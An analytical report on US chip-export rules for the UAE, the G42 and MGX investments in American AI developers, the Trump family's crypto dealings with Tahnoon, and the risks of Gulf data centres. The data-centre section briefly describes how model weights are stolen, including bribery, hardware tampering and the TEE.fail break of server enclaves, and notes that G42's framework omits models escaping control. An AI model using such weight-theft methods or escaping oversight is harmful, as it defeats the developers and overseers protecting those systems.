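BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as reasons for the upgrade. The Federal Register notice also cites the UAE's investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion, and its system for controlling sensitive exports. The military reasons explain why the UAE's armed forces can now buy more American equipment, but they are a weaker argument for sending unlimited chips to G42. For the chips, BIS relies mainly on the May 2025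 agreement and says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

BIS expected its wider exemptions to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork. G42 gains far more from not having to wait for approval, while Washington gives up the chance to refuse a shipment or attach conditions to it. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fears that China could rent the computing power. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the change would make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

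Washington kept some leverage by setting an expiry date. The authorisation for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status, though the rule does not define a US company.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On September 4 Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. If the buyers also got control of the board, Abu Dhabi would be giving up control of its main AI company to secure its chips. The buyers would then also control Presight, which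 G42 controls and in which IHC has a 15% stake.

### Closing the rental route

The July rule dealt mostly with who could receive chips. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies worldwide deals with who can rent them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

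The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE. The threshold applies to all such customers combined, and operators can't avoid it by spreading the work across linked data centres. Data centres that already rented out more than this had 90 days to get a licence.

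The rule almost certainly covers G42, because the July rule's exemptions do not override this class of controls. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence but can't freely rent large numbers of them to Chinese companies. A Chinese customer could still hide behind a front company. Since the rule depends on what the exporter knows, its effectiveness depends largely on how carefully data centres check their customers.

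### The Trump family's business with Tahnoon

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. According to the Senate Democrats, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, an investment company associated with Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The Trump family's companies received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. The stake stayed secret until the Journal revealed it a year later.

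The second deal involved MGX, which invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would pay in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. World Liberty also benefited from the deal, because a stablecoin's issuer holds a dollar in reserve for each token and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance kept the tokens. Bloomberg estimated the Trump family's share at about $30 million a year.

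The Democrats' report says the deal raised World Liberty's "market capitalization" from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. Those figures seem to be the amount of USD1 in circulation, since adding $2 billion of tokens to $127 million gives almost exactly that total. World Liberty owes that money to the token holders, so the figures don't show what the company is worth.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said the secret stake was corruption and demanded that the administration reverse the chip sales. World Liberty said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the deal, and Trump said he didn't know about it because his sons handle the business. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

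The Democrats list ten decisions that favoured the UAE after the investment. In one, in March 2025, a national security panel approved G42's investment in the American chipmaker Cerebras, which had delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. Others include the chip agreement that May, G42's licence that November and Trump's pardon of Binance's founder. The order of events is suggestive, but the Democrats say only that the events "raise the possibility" of payment for favours. They cite no message or witness connecting the money to a decision on chips.

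Some of the decisions also have other plausible explanations. Trump dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for every country. The Commerce Department authorised 35,000 chips for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, on the same day it authorised G42's, which makes it less likely that the World Liberty stake won G42 its licence. The Biden administration had already let Microsoft send chips to the UAE. None of this rules out an exchange, and the July 2026 rule gave G42 better terms than the November 2025 licence.

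Even if the money was not given in exchange for chips, there was a conflict of interest, because Trump's family had taken money from the man who was asking Trump's government for them. The public did not know this. In February 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked World Liberty for documents about the stake, but as a member of the minority he could not compel an answer.

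## Should AI developers rely on Abu Dhabi's money and data centres?

Taking Abu Dhabi's money is less risky for AI developers than running their best models in its data centres. MGX's shares give it almost no formal control over the American companies it has backed, although a developer that needs more money from MGX may hesitate to offend it. If a data centre is in Abu Dhabi, the host government could gain access to the hardware, and Iranian drones could hit it, as the 2026 war showed.

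### What MGX has bought

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Tahnoon about a plan to expand the world's chip production that could cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Abu Dhabi couldn't have paid for that alone, since the higher figure is more than four times the state capital that Davidson estimates Tahnoon controls. Nobody funded the plan on that scale. MGX opened in March 2024 and bought into OpenAI that October.

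| Date | Developer | Funding round or sale | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation | Participant |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Participant |
| 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation | Participant |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation | Buyer |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
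| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation | Co-lead |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-lead |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation | Participant |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Stock market listing at $83 a share | Buyer |

Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the dates of the 2026 private rounds. The National (2025) reports that the board Tahnoon chairs endorsed the investment at $300 billion. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) counts the March 2026 round as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, so the table leaves out some purchases.

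MGX rarely discloses how much it pays. In February 2026 Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* put the planned Anthropic investment at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet by the close on November 19, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic. Even a $900 million investment would have had to grow about 23-fold in nine months to produce that gain, so MGX almost certainly invested far more or bought some of its shares earlier. The gain also changes quickly. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% the next day, which would have cut the stake's value by at least $1.7 billion.

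Accounts differ on when MGX first bought Anthropic shares. EnterpriseAM described Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, while Varghese wrote that MGX already held a stake. Abu Dhabi had invested state money in Anthropic earlier, in March 2024, when a subsidiary of Mubadala, MGX's co-founder, bought about $500 million of the company's shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

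MGX also pays for data centres outside the UAE. In September 2024 it joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership that aimed to raise $30 billion and invest up to $100 billion, including borrowed money. The partnership's largest purchase, at about $40 billion, is the American operator Aligned Data Centers. MGX and its partners have since committed another $5 billion to expand it. In January 2025 MGX became one of four initial investors in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion American data-centre project. By September 2025 Stargate had planned sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity. In France, MGX is building a campus with the AI developer Mistral and the state bank Bpifrance. They announced a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and now plan up to 3, with priority access for Mistral.

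These projects expose developers to much less risk than a campus in Abu Dhabi would. If relations broke down, MGX would be only an investor, and the chips would be subject to American or French law.

### Influence without votes

Anthropic's share structure leaves outside investors with very little power. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, counts four directors elected by a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and three elected by the general vote. If MGX owned 2% of the ordinary voting shares, which together carry 49.9% of the general vote, it would have about 1% of the vote for those three seats, and the founders could fill all three without it.

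MGX has no known board seat at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX. An investor in MGX's position can ask questions, sell its shares or use any rights in its private contracts, but it can't order a company to release or withhold a model.

MGX can also decline to invest again. Suppose a developer has enough cash for a year, needs $30 billion to continue, and expects $3 billion of that from MGX. If MGX stays out, the developer loses a tenth of the money, and other investors may wonder what MGX knows and offer a lower price. Even if MGX makes no threats, executives who foresee this problem may avoid criticising the UAE or look more kindly on a data centre there. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the evidence would be things that executives chose not to do.

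Anthropic is now much less exposed to this pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. Together, these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September. Its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it may need to raise more money, but a listed company can sell shares to thousands of investors.

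OpenAI is more closely tied to Abu Dhabi. By November 2026 it had not listed its shares, MGX had co-led its latest big funding round, and G42 was building a data centre for it. That month Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they cover government permits and Mubadala's investments, among other things. The emirate is therefore OpenAI's investor, data-centre provider and customer, and a dispute over one role could affect the other two.

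### Amodei's memo

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same danger in a Slack message to staff in July 2025, which WIRED obtained. He warned that the implicit promise of money in later funding rounds would give Gulf investors "soft power" over the company. Anthropic would still seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

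Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with rivals that were already taking Gulf money. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," Amodei wrote in the memo, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic would accept purely financial investment, but should refuse if investors asked for more than a financial return. Amodei still opposed large training data centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

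Every developer can make this argument, which weakens it. If each takes the money because the others do, the principle restrains none of them, and Amodei acknowledged that there was a race to the bottom. The promise to refuse conditions is also hardest to keep when a company is short of cash.

Anthropic took money from the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) in September 2025, as part of a $13 billion round, and from MGX in the three 2026 sales. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists MGX as a significant investor in the May round rather than one of its leaders. No conditions on these investments have become public. Anthropic is not on the list of American companies that BIS exempted from chip licences in the UAE, which suggests that it has not planned its own data centres there. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which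 are all on the list. MGX praised Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", as The National (2026) reports. MGX gave up nothing by saying this, so a better test of its support for safety would be whether it invested again after Anthropic had delayed a profitable model for safety reasons.

OpenAI's leaders have been more comfortable with the Gulf. In a July 2024 newspaper article, Altman described the future of AI as a choice between democratic and authoritarian control. Ten months later, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE as the first project in a programme to spread "democratic AI". These positions are consistent only if AI made by an American company counts as democratic regardless of who governs the country where it runs.

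Other Gulf states offer different combinations of money and hardware. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, develops models, builds data centres and invests, work that Abu Dhabi divides between G42 and MGX. It put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026 and now holds SpaceX shares instead, according to Fortune (2026). Qatar's QIA is mainly an investor, with money in both xAI and Anthropic, although Qatar has begun to plan its own data centres. Anthropic earlier refused Saudi money but accepted other investors. In June, Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) judged that the UAE had the largest private stake in the AI race of any Gulf state.

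### The case against data centres in the UAE

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case against Gulf data centres in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years, and argued that the United States should not build its largest AI clusters under a Middle Eastern dictatorship, just as it would not have built the Manhattan Project there. Aschenbrenner warned that the host could seize the machines or let China steal the models, and could gain influence without doing either because everyone would know it had the power to.

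A thief would target a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. An operator can encrypt the weights and keep the keys in the United States, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Special hardware is supposed to protect the decrypted weights even from someone with physical access to the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers defeated such protections on Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000, in an attack they called TEE.fail.

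Training models only in America and using data centres in the UAE just to serve customers would not solve this problem, because a data centre also needs a model's weights to answer users' questions. The risk depends more on which models a company runs in the UAE, since nobody needs to steal the weights of an older model that anyone can already download.

Seizure is less likely while Abu Dhabi depends on American weapons and chips. A government that took over a data centre would lose its supply of new hardware and put its investments abroad at risk. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest if AI comes to matter more than any of those things, and developers who believe their own forecasts about AI can't easily dismiss it.

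The UAE would also gain power even if it kept to every agreement. If the 100,000 chips a year agreed for G42 were GB300s, one year's supply would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, more than the cluster of roughly 200,000 chips on which xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025. Leading developers have since built larger clusters, and G42 has yet to produce a frontier model. But chips are probably harder to replace than researchers, whom Abu Dhabi can afford to hire.

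### The case for them

Supporters first point out that American data centres often wait years for a grid connection, while Abu Dhabi's government can provide land, power and capital together. Its state energy company Masdar is building a plant intended to supply a steady gigawatt from 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, for about $6 billion. The 5-gigawatt campus would need five such plants, or nearly the whole output of the country's only nuclear power station. The UAE doesn't have that much power to spare, so it would have to build new capacity. Aschenbrenner argued that America could build that capacity at home with natural gas if it relaxed its own rules.

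Washington had more bargaining power in 2025 than David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, implied when he argued that refusing to sell American chips would push the Gulf towards China. Huawei could not have replaced those chips at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, fewer than half the number the UAE was due to import annually from the United States. Sacks's argument is growing stronger as Huawei expands.

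The best argument for the plan is that American companies would operate most of the chips. They could check their customers, install updates and cut off anyone who broke the rules. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit that had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. But Microsoft acted only after the Guardian reported on the unit, so operators may not notice abuse on their own. An operator would also find it harder to cut off the government that hosts its data centre.

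### What the 2026 war changed

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

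Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of them. The design protects against fires and power cuts, which rarely happen in several places at once, but an enemy can attack several zones at the same time.

Nvidia estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Spreading the project across several sites, as the UAE has considered, would limit the damage from one strike but leave more places to defend. An attack would interrupt the services running in the data centres it hit, though it wouldn't destroy a model that has copies elsewhere. A developer that relied on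 the UAE for a large share of its computing power would have nowhere to move those services quickly.

### G42's safety promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, G42 and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required them to publish plans for managing severe risks. G42 (2025) published its framework the following February, with help from SaferAI and METR, two nonprofits that work on AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, made the same commitment but had not published a framework by December 2025.

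The framework sets thresholds for two dangers. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that are much more harmful. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate attacks capable of causing critical damage. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible additions, so a model that escaped its operators' control would not cross a threshold unless it also had one of these biological or cyber capabilities.

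G42 begins testing its models with benchmarks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a rule under which G42 presumes a model safe if it scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold for a dangerous skill. This saves a company behind the frontier from repeating expensive tests, but it works only if the benchmarks measure that skill. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which G42 ranks in four levels for deployment and four for security. G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't reach the required deployment level, and must stop making the model more capable if it can't reach the required security level.

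A board of four G42 executives, including the general counsel, oversees these decisions. Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, so the framework offers little protection if he wants a model that the board considers unsafe.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%, and above the median of 18%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework. G42's rank depends heavily on its score of 38% for governance. Its average across the other three categories is just under 20%, which would put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind as well.

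The grades measure companies' written promises, so they can't show whether G42 keeps its own. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) is the company's own account. The framework applies to G42's models, so it would not protect OpenAI's weights in a building that G42 owns.

### Human rights

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have long accused the UAE of jailing peaceful critics and spying on them. The best-known prisoner is Ahmed Mansoor, an activist whom Project Raven's hackers had targeted. He has been in prison since 2017. In July 2024, a mass trial of more than 80 people ended with new sentences for him and dozens of others, many of them for life. The government said the defendants had set up a terrorist organisation and had received a fair trial.

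The UAE is also accused of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the United States found in January 2025 to have committed genocide. A year earlier, a panel of United Nations experts had called reports of arms deliveries through Chad credible. The UAE denies supplying weapons and says its flights carried aid. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction and did not rule on the facts.

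Amodei answered the moral objection by saying that refusing to let any bad person benefit is a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The financial benefit is fairly small, since MGX's $20 billion gain on Anthropic equals about 1.3% of the state capital that Davidson estimates Tahnoon controls. Access to AI seems a more serious concern, because a government that already monitors its critics could use a good language model to transcribe, translate and search far more conversations than its agents could listen to. Microsoft says its agreement with G42 includes binding commitments on responsible use. Outsiders can't check how well these commitments work, and a customer with its own chips and a downloaded model can run it without any American company's permission.

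### How far the arguments reach IHC

IHC acquired its clearest link to a frontier developer by accident. IHC and its subsidiary Alpha Dhabi invested in SpaceX in 2022, according to Fortune, when it was a rocket and satellite company. SpaceX's takeover of xAI then made them part-owners of an AI developer. IHC has since sold some of its shares, and there is no sign that it has any say over xAI's models. IHC also has an indirect interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through its half of Alpha Wave's management company. Neither holding gives IHC much of the influence that comes from funding a developer's next round. That influence belongs to MGX, and to Tahnoon as MGX's chairman.

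The objections to Gulf data centres hardly apply to IHC, which has no known role in Stargate UAE and no exemption from the chip licence requirement. G42's safety framework doesn't bind IHC either. The human rights criticism is more relevant, because IHC owns 15% of Presight, which sells data-analysis systems to governments, including for public safety. IHC can't control how Presight's customers use these systems, but it chose to buy the shares and earns part of the profit.
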